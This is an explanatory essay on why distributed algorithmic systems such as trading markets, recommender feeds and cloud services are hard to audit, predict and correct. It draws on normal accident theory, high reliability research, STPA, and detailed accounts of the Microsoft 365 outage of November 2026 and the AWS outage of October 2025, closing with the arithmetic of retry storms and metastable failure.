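# Algorithmic systems that are hard to oversee because they are spread across many interacting parts

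## What these systems are and what overseeing them requires

A distributed algorithmic system is made up of many components, which are the programs, services, firms and human operators that act on one another within it. No single party runs the whole system. Stock markets, recommendation feeds and cloud services are familiar examples. These systems are hard to oversee because every component can work as its owner intended while the whole system does something nobody planned, and investigators may then need months to establish what happened.

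When someone places an order to buy shares in the United States, the broker's software must choose where to send it. Min and Borch (2022) count thirteen national exchanges and more than forty alternative venues in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*. At the chosen exchange, the order enters an electronic order book, which is the running record of offers to buy and sell. The fastest trading firms' programs respond to a change in that book within millionths of a second.

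The posts in a social media feed come from creators, who often imitate posts that recently did well. A recommender system, the set of algorithms that choose and order what a user sees, ranks each post against many others. Moderators remove some posts, and advertisers bid for the space between them. The system then uses what the user clicks or skips as data for the next ranking.

When a shopper pays online, the checkout page probably runs on servers that the shop rents from a cloud provider. The page sends the card details to a payment company, which contacts the card network. The network then contacts the shopper's bank, where a fraud model approves or refuses the charge. Several of these firms may rent from the same cloud provider without the shop knowing, so an outage at that provider, like the one at Amazon Web Services in October 2025, can stop the payment at more than one point.

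In *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011) call this sort of arrangement a coalition of systems. A coalition has no owner to decide which systems belong, as the US Air Force can when it joins several systems into one. Its members may be competitors who guard their information, replace their software without consulting anyone and leave when it suits them. They have to agree on protocols for exchanging messages, and those protocols are about the only thing anyone can design for the coalition as a whole.

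### Opaque models and opaque interactions

A single large neural network contains so many learned numbers that even its developers struggle to explain a given output. But because the model is one object, its owner can keep it unchanged, give it the same input twice and examine its internal workings.

Opacity between components is a separate problem, and it can arise even when every component is simple. A stop-loss order is a one-line rule to sell a holding if its loss passes a set level. When the rule fires, the sale pushes the price down a little, which can trigger another firm's stop-loss order and push the price down further. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its own input. Stop-loss orders stay hidden until they fire, as Min and Borch point out, so no firm can know how many other firms' orders are set just below the current price, even if it reads every line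 of its own code.

Sommerville and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two kinds of complexity. "Epistemic" complexity comes from a lack of knowledge. The relations between parts are stable but too numerous to follow, so better analysis helps. "Inherent" complexity comes from relations that change while the system runs. For example, one component may check another's output less and less as that output proves reliable, then check it more strictly after a failure. Analysis before launch cannot capture these changes because they depend on how people use the system and on its surroundings. The claim that nobody can fully predict a coalition rests on argument rather than measurement, but it is hard to see how anyone could analyse a competitor's software update before it exists.

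Products built on AI models often have both kinds of opacity. The firm that trains a language model, the firm that builds an application on it and the firm that deploys the application can each add a system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes the model's answers. According to *Position is Power* (2025), deployers and users are often unaware of the prompts that others added, so they cannot see the combination behind a given answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may never learn of a risk. The supplier may keep the risk confidential, the supplier may not know of it, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' technologies interact in use. A duty to disclose would address only the first of these.

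Firms in the chain also have little reason to look for problems beyond their own component. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how each firm tends to answer for the component it directly controls and may ignore harm elsewhere. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that every boundary between organisations brings its own trade secrets and gaps in documentation. It also argues on conceptual grounds, without measuring the rate, that the chain grows faster than anyone can trace it once AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) start further agents.

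### Audit, prediction and correction

Overseeing a system here means being able to find out what it is doing (audit), foresee what it will do (predict), and change or stop it in time (correct). Control engineering specifies fairly exactly what these abilities require. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, lists four conditions for controlling any process. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) give nearly the same list for safety management, with nuclear power in mind.

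Audit depends on observation, and observing a system of many firms requires logs from every component that mattered, clocks that agree, and the right to read records held by other companies. Even accurate records can be misleading. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, engineers had wired a valve indicator to show that power had reached the valve, but the operators took it to show that the valve had moved.

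To predict a system's behavior, someone needs a model of the whole system, including its present state and the likely effect of each possible action. Leveson traces many accidents to a human or software controller with a wrong model. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, for example, left the mooring wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut. In a coalition the problem is more basic, because each firm models its own part and nobody is responsible for modeling the rest.

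Correcting these systems takes time, authority and an agreed goal. Commands take time to arrive, the process takes time to respond, and sensors report only at intervals, so a controller always acts on slightly old information. Authority usually stops at the edge of the firm, so a broker can switch off its own programs but nobody else's. The goal is also unsettled, because a trading firm wants profit and a regulator wants an orderly market. Auditors have nothing definite to check for until somebody decides what counts as a malfunction.

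### Perrow's normal accidents

After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of why oversight of some systems fails. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* sets out the theory, which classifies systems along two dimensions.

Interactive complexity is the potential for components to affect one another in ways that operators did not expect and cannot readily see or understand. In a linear process such as an assembly line, by contrast, a stoppage at one station has obvious effects at the next. Tight coupling means that a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack in which to intervene. It allows cascades, which are failures that spread because the loss of one part overloads or misleads the next. During the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes, a computer fault at the New York Stock Exchange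 diverted orders to its rival Nasdaq, and the surge overwhelmed Nasdaq's systems too.

Perrow held that when a system has both high interactive complexity and tight coupling, a small local failure will sooner or later grow into an accident that no one could have foreseen or prevented. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* quotes a passage in which he explains that he calls such accidents "normal" because they follow inevitably from characteristics of the system. The same commentary objects that these two characteristics do not produce accidents on their own. Interactive complexity makes oversight harder by interfering with audit and prediction, and tight coupling takes away the time to correct failures.

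Perrow was also pessimistic about remedies, because safety devices add parts and therefore interactions. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that the United States should close its nuclear plants. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his point about backup devices but reject his conclusion. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling between parts, which often makes a system simpler. And they can limit harm without predicting its cause, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats without listing every way it might sink.

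### The high reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and colleagues studied organisations that do dangerous work but rarely have accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They found that staff across these organisations worry about small failures and report them, distrust simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from failures, and defer to expertise over rank in an emergency. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. If organisations like these can run hazardous technology safely for decades, accidents cannot be as inevitable as Perrow thought.

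Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that this reply picks the wrong examples. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers behind the reply also chose organisations for their good records, so their studies cannot show that the organisations' shared habits caused those records. The staff they described knew nearly everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity.

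The aborted landing matters most for distributed systems because it shows that whether someone can safely be given local authority to stop a process depends on what is happening around them. A sailor can safely have the power to abort a landing because aborting leads to a safe state and, with little other traffic nearby, disturbs nobody else. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

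Min and Borch applied both theories to algorithmic trading, drawing on 189 interviews across the industry and fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about fifty people. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that linked the firm to its market in Illinois. The network company had laid the cables well apart so that no single accident would cut both. Tyler's trading program was located beside the exchange's computers and kept running, but staff in London lost their fast view of its orders. They judged their slower tool for watching the market inadequate and shut down the firm's trading. Their response largely followed high reliability practice, but it still took almost thirty minutes. Knight Capital, another trading firm, had ruined itself in forty-five.

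A worse problem, which neither theory had dealt with properly, arises when many firms pull out of the market at once. Pulling out is prudent for each firm alone, but those who still need to sell find no buyers and prices fall further, as happened in the Flash Crash. Min and Borch conclude that good practice inside firms is worthwhile but can, in some conditions, make the market less stable.

### Whether the theory can be tested

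The evidence that Leveson and colleagues collect contradicts Perrow's prediction that systems high on both dimensions have more accidents than others. Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and airliners crash very rarely. The chart puts manufacturing in the safest corner, although manufacturing includes oil refineries and chemical plants with high accident rates. The chart fails partly because Perrow graded whole industries, even though two plants in the same industry can have quite different designs.

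Perrow admitted in a footnote that the gradings might partly reflect how often each kind of system was known to fail, which would make the theory's predictions circular. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, doubt that any evidence could refute the theory, because a system with a clean record could still have an accident, and an analyst can draw the system's boundary so that a given event does or does not count. This leaves much room for interpretation. Other scholars had treated the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident, but Perrow said it was not one and blamed wrongdoing by financiers. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, concludes that the concepts are ill-defined and that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents.

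These objections are damaging if the theory is supposed to forecast accident rates, but much less so if its two dimensions are used as a checklist. An engineer can determine whether a particular design lets operators see how components interact, and how long they have before a change spreads, without accepting that disaster is inevitable.

### Safety in the whole, faults in the parts

Leveson and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by Perrow and the high reliability researchers, that accidents begin with something failing. Their counterexample is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, it unfolded its legs, and the movement produced a brief spurious signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The lander crashed even though its legs, software and engines all worked as designed.

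Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench by testing how often it sticks, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it connects to. A part that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. Reactors of the Chernobyl design were unsafe despite a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. Certifying every component of a distributed system leaves the interactions between components unexamined. Financial regulators still often work component by component. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes rules that assume a direct causal link between one firm's error and a disorderly market.

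Richard Cook, a physician who studied medical accidents, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always run with several faults present. Each fault is too small to cause an accident alone, removing them all would cost too much, and the mix keeps changing as people replace equipment and procedures. The system still works because it has backups and its operators keep adjusting it. Cook therefore rejects the search for a single "root cause" and warns that the fixes people add after an accident tend to increase coupling and complexity.

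Cook states all this in eighteen short propositions with almost no data, so they rest on experienced judgement. Practitioners outside medicine have recognised their own work in them. In Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a web operations engineer wanted Cook's account to be required reading for people who run large websites. Cook's account conflicts with Leveson's on one point. Cook says that catastrophe requires several failures, but in Leveson's Mars example no component failed. The two accounts are consistent only if "failure" also covers a mistake in the design of the whole system.

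The faults Cook describes, which do no harm until particular conditions occur, are called latent defects. The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints of the space shuttle *Challenger* had a latent defect. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and engineers worried about how the rings would behave in the cold. NASA launched in cold weather in 1986, partly because each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but the failure of the first ring caused the second to fail too. Some people at NASA had long known that the second ring was not a real backup. According to Leveson, that information never reached the database at the responsible space flight centre, and the people who decided to launch did not know it.

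## How faults that are harmless alone combine

To test a component, an engineer has to choose how much traffic arrives, what hardware the component runs on, and how quickly other components reply. A pass shows that the component works under those conditions. In service, other components set the conditions, and the owners of those components can change them without telling anyone.

Suppose a shop's payment program keeps each unfinished payment in memory until the bank replies. In the shop's tests, the bank replies within a second. One day it takes thirty seconds, thirty times as many payments pile up, and the program runs out of memory. The bank's engineers would call thirty seconds slow but tolerable, and the shop's engineers would find that their code works as designed. Testing either system more thoroughly against its own specification would not help, because the problem is the shop's engineers'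 assumption that the bank would reply quickly.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not open their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations, and courts and government offices in several countries lost email, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The fault was in the networking gateway, a large group of servers that connect users to Microsoft's services.

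In July, Microsoft had changed the Windows software on these servers to fix an earlier problem. The new code contained a latent defect called lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared piece of data, and contention arises when many tasks wait for the same lock. Microsoft deployed the change in stages over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months.

Microsoft's load tests had not revealed the defect because they "tended to focus on our weaker hardware", which had fewer cores, as the company executive Charles Lamanna explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A processor with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can compete for a lock. The newer, more powerful servers were therefore the most vulnerable. Laboratory traffic also differed from real traffic.

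Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that exposed the defect:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity. Nearly 14% was out of service while engineers installed a new version, which meant about 16% more traffic for each remaining server.
- Traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had moved onto the gateway. Microsoft runs two separate gateways so that most services can switch if one has trouble. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams to switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used.
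- About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says that these three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect. With it, servers began to run out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. Traffic management software then sent users to the servers that still worked, as usual. This raised the load on those servers until they hit the same defect, causing a cascade of failures. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which cites the final report. If total traffic had stayed the same, each working server would have received about five times its normal share.

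Once North American capacity ran out, the software sent traffic to other continents. Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units to stop failures from spreading, but a further fault, which its preliminary account did not describe, let them spread anyway. CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports measurements by the network monitoring company Kentik showing that Santiago and Chicago lost traffic first, and that within 14 minutes half of the 32 worst-hit locations were handling less than half their normal traffic. Kentik counts from about 17:35 UTC, over an hour after Microsoft's official start of 16:20, probably because the first server failures were too few to detect from outside.

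Microsoft's engineers received an alert at 16:20 but took three hours to establish that the servers were overloaded because so many others were unavailable, not because users were sending unusual amounts of traffic. They identified the competing processes only at about 00:30, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. Diagnostic data scattered across separate tracking systems caused some of the delay, according to internal memos described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show*. Staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to keep a shared record of what they had ruled out.

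Undoing the defect was also slow. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing changes could not quickly remove one that was months old, according to a post by Lamanna quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Engineers had to write a new update and began installing it at 07:20 on 13 November. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Waiting requests overloaded many servers as soon as they came back, a pattern that researchers call metastable failure. Teams and several other services had switched to the second gateway by then. Exchange Online could not do so "for scale reasons", according to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

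The published accounts show that the defect and all three conditions were present, but not that each condition was necessary. Isolated servers began to fail in some regions after the Teams switch, hours before the American peak, so a different combination might have been enough. The explanation for the missing 14% also changed within a week, from an unrelated problem the day before in the preliminary report to planned maintenance in the final one.

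Microsoft owned the gateway, Windows, Teams and Exchange Online, so it could read every record and change every part. Few distributed algorithmic systems give anyone that much access. People outside Microsoft had much less information. Complaints about Google's Gmail rose more than fortyfold on the outage-tracking site Downdetector. Kehoe, in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, attributes the rise to senders who thought the problem was on their own side.

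According to the memos, Lamanna told a review meeting that the gateway component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". The remark recalls the eroded O-rings on *Challenger*. If engineers had become used to failures that did no lasting damage, they had less reason to ask what a larger one would do.

### Counting the combinations

Coincidences like this are less surprising than they seem, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. Take a system of 100 components, each of which is in some unusual state on 1 day in 100. The state might be maintenance, a software update or a surge in traffic, and it does no harm alone. The number of different groups of three is

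100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700.

The chance that three particular components are all in their unusual state on the same day is (1/100)³, or 1 in a million. If 1 triple in 1,000 is harmful, there are about 162 harmful triples. One of them would then occur about every 6,200 days, or 17 years, so many engineers would never see it happen.

With 300 components there are 4,455,100 triples, of which about 4,455 are harmful, and a harmful one occurs about every 224 days. Each component is as reliable as before, but tripling the number of components has multiplied the number of triples by nearly 28.

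Nobody has measured the share of harmful triples in a real system, so the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. Multiplying the three probabilities requires a larger assumption, that the components are independent. This means that an unusual state in one makes an unusual state in another neither more nor less likely.

Components often don't enter unusual states independently, because they share causes such as a busy shopping day or a common supplier. Suppose each of 100 components is in an unusual state on 1 day in 100 on average, but only on the busiest tenth of days. On a busy day, each then has a 1 in 10 chance of being in its unusual state. Averaged over all days, the chance that a given three are in unusual states on the same day rises from 1 in a million under independence to 1 in 10,000, and a harmful combination occurs about every two months instead of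 every 17 years. Operators can also make some combinations impossible by never servicing two components at once or by banning updates during peak hours.

Latent defects also make harmful combinations more likely, because they are present every day. If a harmful combination of three states includes a latent defect, only the other two need to coincide, which happens on 1 day in 10,000. Microsoft's gateway had such a defect from July onwards, and one of the two remaining conditions, the American traffic peak, occurred every working day.

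### Hidden links in machine learning systems

The counting argument depends on being able to list the components and say which ones affect each other. Machine learning makes that list harder to draw up. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on the company's experience of running such systems.

They called their first point "changing anything changes everything". In ordinary software, an engineer can often change one module without affecting the others. A trained model mixes its inputs, so the weight it places on one depends on all the rest. For example, a lender's model might estimate risk from income and rent, which tend to rise together, so training spreads the weight across both. If the company that supplies the rent figures starts collecting them less carefully, the next round of training will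 shift weight towards income, and applicants whose own rent record is unchanged will get different scores. Adding or removing an input also shifts the other weights, as does changing how engineers select the training examples.

Sculley and colleagues also warned about "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. A marketing team at the lender might find the risk scores in a shared log and start sending loan offers to everyone who scores below 0.3. When the risk team later recalibrates the scores, the number of offers jumps, and neither team can easily see why. The offers also change who applies for loans, and therefore the data used in the next round of training. No diagram of the system would show this feedback loop, because the marketing team never asked permission to use the scores.

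The paper does not count failures, but later work supplies some figures. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health and farming in India, Africa and the United States. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one data problem that caused trouble further along, often much later. Such interviews show that these problems are common but do not measure how often they cause outages.

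An outage at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many of the world's websites, shows how far a failure can be from its cause. The company explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that its engineers changed access permissions on a database, which caused a query listing the inputs for a bot-detecting model to return duplicate entries. The list normally had about 60 inputs, and the software that loaded it on Cloudflare's servers had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the list over that limit, which crashed the software and made large numbers of websites unreachable. Nobody had altered the model, and staff at first suspected an attack.

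However, Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed the outages of one of Google's oldest and largest machine learning systems and found that most came from the ordinary difficulties of running a program across many machines and had little to do with machine learning. Such systems already have many hidden links, and machine learning adds more.

### Testing many combinations at once

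Testing each of the 161,700 triples separately, at an hour per test, would take more than 18 years on one test system. Combinatorial testing avoids most of this work by covering many combinations in each run. For example, a program with ten on/off settings has 120 possible groups of three settings, and each group can be set in eight ways, which makes 960 cases. Each run fixes all ten settings, so it covers 120 cases at once. Thirteen carefully chosen runs can cover all 960 cases, whereas trying every arrangement of the ten settings would take 1,024 runs.

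The method is useful only if failures depend on a few factors at a time. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo checked this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). They reviewed failure reports for several kinds of software and counted how many conditions had to hold at the same time to trigger each failure. The table gives the share of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

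| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in the data needed more than six. But these were single programs, and the reports covered only failures that someone had noticed and diagnosed, which probably favours simple ones.

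In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan and colleagues (2014) examined 198 failures in five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines. About three quarters of the failures needed more than one event to trigger them, and 90% needed no more than three. When several events were involved, their order mattered in 88% of cases. A test plan that covers every combination of settings but ignores the order of events would miss many of these failures.

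The more basic limitation is that testers must first list the factors to vary. Microsoft's outage needed only a handful of conditions, few enough for combinatorial testing to cover. But testers who varied traffic and spare capacity on machines with few cores could have tried every combination of those factors and still missed the defect, because they did not vary the number of cores.

### Injecting faults on purpose

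Engineers can also cause failures in the running system and watch what happens. Netflix made this practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes the procedure. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix is the number of videos that customers start each second. They predict that this measure will hold steady under a particular fault, inject the fault for a small group of users, and compare that group with a control group. Because the experiment runs on the real system, it includes connections between parts that no one has documented.

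Injecting faults at random is an inefficient way to find the rare combinations that cause failures. With 100 services that can each be working or not, there are 2^100 possible patterns of failure, a 31-digit number. Alvaro and colleagues describe a more selective method in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016), which they tried at Netflix. Their program starts from a request that succeeded and traces the services it relied on. It works out which sets of faults would cut every known route to success and injects one of those sets, skipping faults that could not have affected the result. If the request fails, engineers have found a weakness. If it still succeeds, there must be a backup route the program had not recorded, so the program adds that route and recalculates.

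Fault injection in its usual form would probably not have exposed Microsoft's defect either, because the defect appeared only under heavy load on particular hardware. Engineers keep these experiments small to avoid harming customers, and shutting down a few servers when demand was low would have left the others with spare capacity. An experiment large enough to reveal the defect might have caused the outage. Firms also need permission to inject faults into systems they don't control.

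### Working backwards from the hazard

An analyst using Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the outcome to avoid and works out how the system's controllers could cause it. The method is based on her view that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not a part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, divides the analysis into four steps.

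A small web service illustrates how faults that are harmless alone can combine. It has ten servers, each able to handle 120 requests a second. It receives 1,000 requests a second, so each server handles 100. A program called a traffic manager directs users away from any server that stops responding.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts name the loss they want to prevent, here customers being unable to use the service. They then name the hazard that could lead to it, which is a server receiving more requests than it can handle.
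2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of every controller, the actions it can take and the information it receives. The traffic manager directs requests, and the servers report every few seconds whether they are responding. Above it, engineers can update the servers or override the manager.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each action the analysts ask four things: whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. Redirecting traffic is safe after one server fails, since the other nine get 111 requests each. After a second failure the remaining eight get 125 each, which is more than they can handle, and redirecting will bring them all down.
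4. **Explain how each unsafe action could happen.** The servers report only whether they are responding, so the manager treats any responding server as having room. Or engineers may have installed an update that cut each server's real limit to 105, in which case the first failure is enough to start the cascade.

The analysts could then require servers to report their spare capacity, and the manager to turn some users away when there is none. They only need to ask what happens if a server can handle less than the manager's designers assumed, without having to guess the cause, such as an update that might lead to lock contention.

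That example is easy partly because the outage had already happened. The *STPA Handbook* reports that in comparisons, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software that had not failed. Much of this evidence comes from people who developed or promote the method, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents. STPA also does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so engineers with hundreds of scenarios must use their judgement to decide which to deal with first.

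The diagram in the second step is hardest to draw when a system spans many firms. The web service's engineers can draw their own servers and traffic manager, but they may not know that a customer's app retries every second when it gets no answer, or that a neighbouring service will switch its traffic to their servers in an emergency. Unless the other firms disclose such rules, the analysts will leave them off the diagram and will not examine them in the next two steps.

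## How cloud services stay down after the first fault is fixed

Repairing a fault does not always end the outage it caused. Late on 19 October 2025, the network addresses of one database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in northern Virginia disappeared. Engineers restored them in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but customers had trouble for almost another 12 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains both parts of the outage in unusual detail. All times are Pacific.

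### How the addresses disappeared

The database service, DynamoDB, stores data for AWS's customers and for many of AWS's own services. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numeric addresses. DynamoDB's addresses belong to load balancers, which spread incoming requests over the servers behind them. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they have to change whenever AWS adds machines or a machine breaks, so software keeps them up to date.

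AWS split this software into two parts. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a plan that lists which of them should receive traffic and what share each should get. The DNS Enactor writes the plan into DNS. Three Enactors run independently in separate groups of data centres, so the others can continue if one fails. Before it starts, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the service's endpoints (the names that programs look up) one by one. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

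On 19 October these rules combined badly:

1. One Enactor made its check, started work and ran into unusually long delays. It had to retry its updates on several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had given the right answer earlier, but that answer was now out of date.
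4. The second Enactor's clean-up found a plan many generations older than its own and deleted it. That plan was now the one in use, so every address for the endpoint vanished.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the programs act. The defect was latent and caused a failure only when one Enactor ran slowly enough for its check to go out of date and another started its clean-up at just the wrong moment. AWS's account does not explain the original delay. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so people had to repair the records by hand. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, but this race could not have happened with only one, which fits Perrow's warning that backup devices add interactions.

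### Twelve hours of recovery

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 PM. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM, and by 1:15 they had repaired some internal tools they needed for the rest of the work. Customers could not open support cases during this time. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account information was returning invalid answers, which locked legitimate users out. The DNS records were complete again at 2:25 AM.

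By then the problem had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. A management program at EC2 holds a lease, a time-limited record of control, on each physical machine. It renews the lease by checking the machine's state every few minutes, and this check depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

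At 2:25 the management program began to set up new leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. The program was fully occupied but made no progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established recovery procedure, so engineers moved cautiously and tried several remedies. At 4:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the program. The restarts emptied the queues, and every lease was back by 5:28.

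EC2 could now start servers, but each new server also needs a network configuration before it can communicate. Hours of delayed configuration changes had piled up, and by 6:21 the system that distributes them was delivering them late, so new servers started without a working network connection. Delays did not return to normal until 10:36.

The late configurations then caused healthy machines to fail health checks on another service, Network Load Balancer. These checks regularly test servers and load-balancing machines and remove any that fail. The checks were running on new servers whose network configuration had not fully arrived, so a healthy machine could fail one check, drop out of service, pass the next and return. This switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned off the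 automatic failover, all the healthy machines came back, and the connection errors stopped.

EC2 was fully working at 1:50 PM, and AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM. Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning for their databases to recover. Redshift's automation had tried to replace machines while EC2 could not supply new ones, which left those databases stuck partway through the change.

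The network backlog was an ordinary queue that took hours to clear, and the health checks were reacting to ongoing network delays. The lease problem was different because the management program still could not recover even though DynamoDB was working again.

### Metastable failure

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave this pattern its name. A metastable failure is a degraded state that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended. A service reaches it in stages:

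- **Stable.** The load is low enough for the service to recover by itself from any temporary shock.
- **Vulnerable.** The service works normally, but a large enough shock could push it into lasting failure.
- **Trigger.** A surge in requests or a loss of capacity overloads the service.
- **Self-sustaining failure.** A feedback loop keeps the service overloaded although the trigger has gone.

Companies deliberately run their services in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of popular answers, might handle 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Requests time out before the answers can be copied into the cache, so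 the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

Restarting such a system often works because it breaks the loop. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, the AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2021) gives this as a main reason why restarts work for large distributed systems as well as simple appliances. The restarts at 4:14 AM had this effect.

### The arithmetic of retries

The most familiar feedback loop is the retry storm. When a program gets no answer within a set time, it usually sends its request again. This is sensible if the first request was lost, but if the server is only slow, the second request adds to its work.

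Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Clients that get no answer within two seconds retry once. The server can't detect that a client has stopped waiting for the first answer, so it processes both copies of the request.

Some of the machines fail, and capacity dips to 600 for one minute. The queue grows by 100 requests a second at first. After 12 seconds it holds 1,200, which takes two seconds to work through, so requests that arrive from then on will time out. Two seconds later their retries begin to arrive. The offered load, meaning everything that reaches the server, is now

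700 first attempts + 700 retries = 1,400 requests a second.

By the end of the minute, about 38,000 requests are waiting. When the machines come back, capacity returns to 1,000 requests per second, but the offered load is still 1,400, so the queue grows by 400 every second. New requests wait more than half a minute, time out and produce retries, which keep the load at 1,400. The server is running at full capacity, but almost all its responses go to clients that have already timed out. It can no longer handle the load of 700 that it handled easily before the dip, even though its capacity is the same.

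To recover without a restart, the service must receive fewer than 500 first attempts a second, because retries double the load and it can handle only 1,000 requests a second. Cutting first attempts from 700 to 600 a second would not help, because the total would still be 1,200. At 450, the total would be 900, and the queue would shrink by 100 requests a second. After about six minutes, the waiting time would fall below two seconds, retries would stop, and the full 700 first attempts a second could return.

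Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. A metastable failure cannot occur while the load is below the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load or reduce the capacity. Here that limit is 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500, so the service is stable below 500 and vulnerable between 500 and 1,000. With two retries per request, the limit would fall to 333, and with unlimited retries there would be no stable region.

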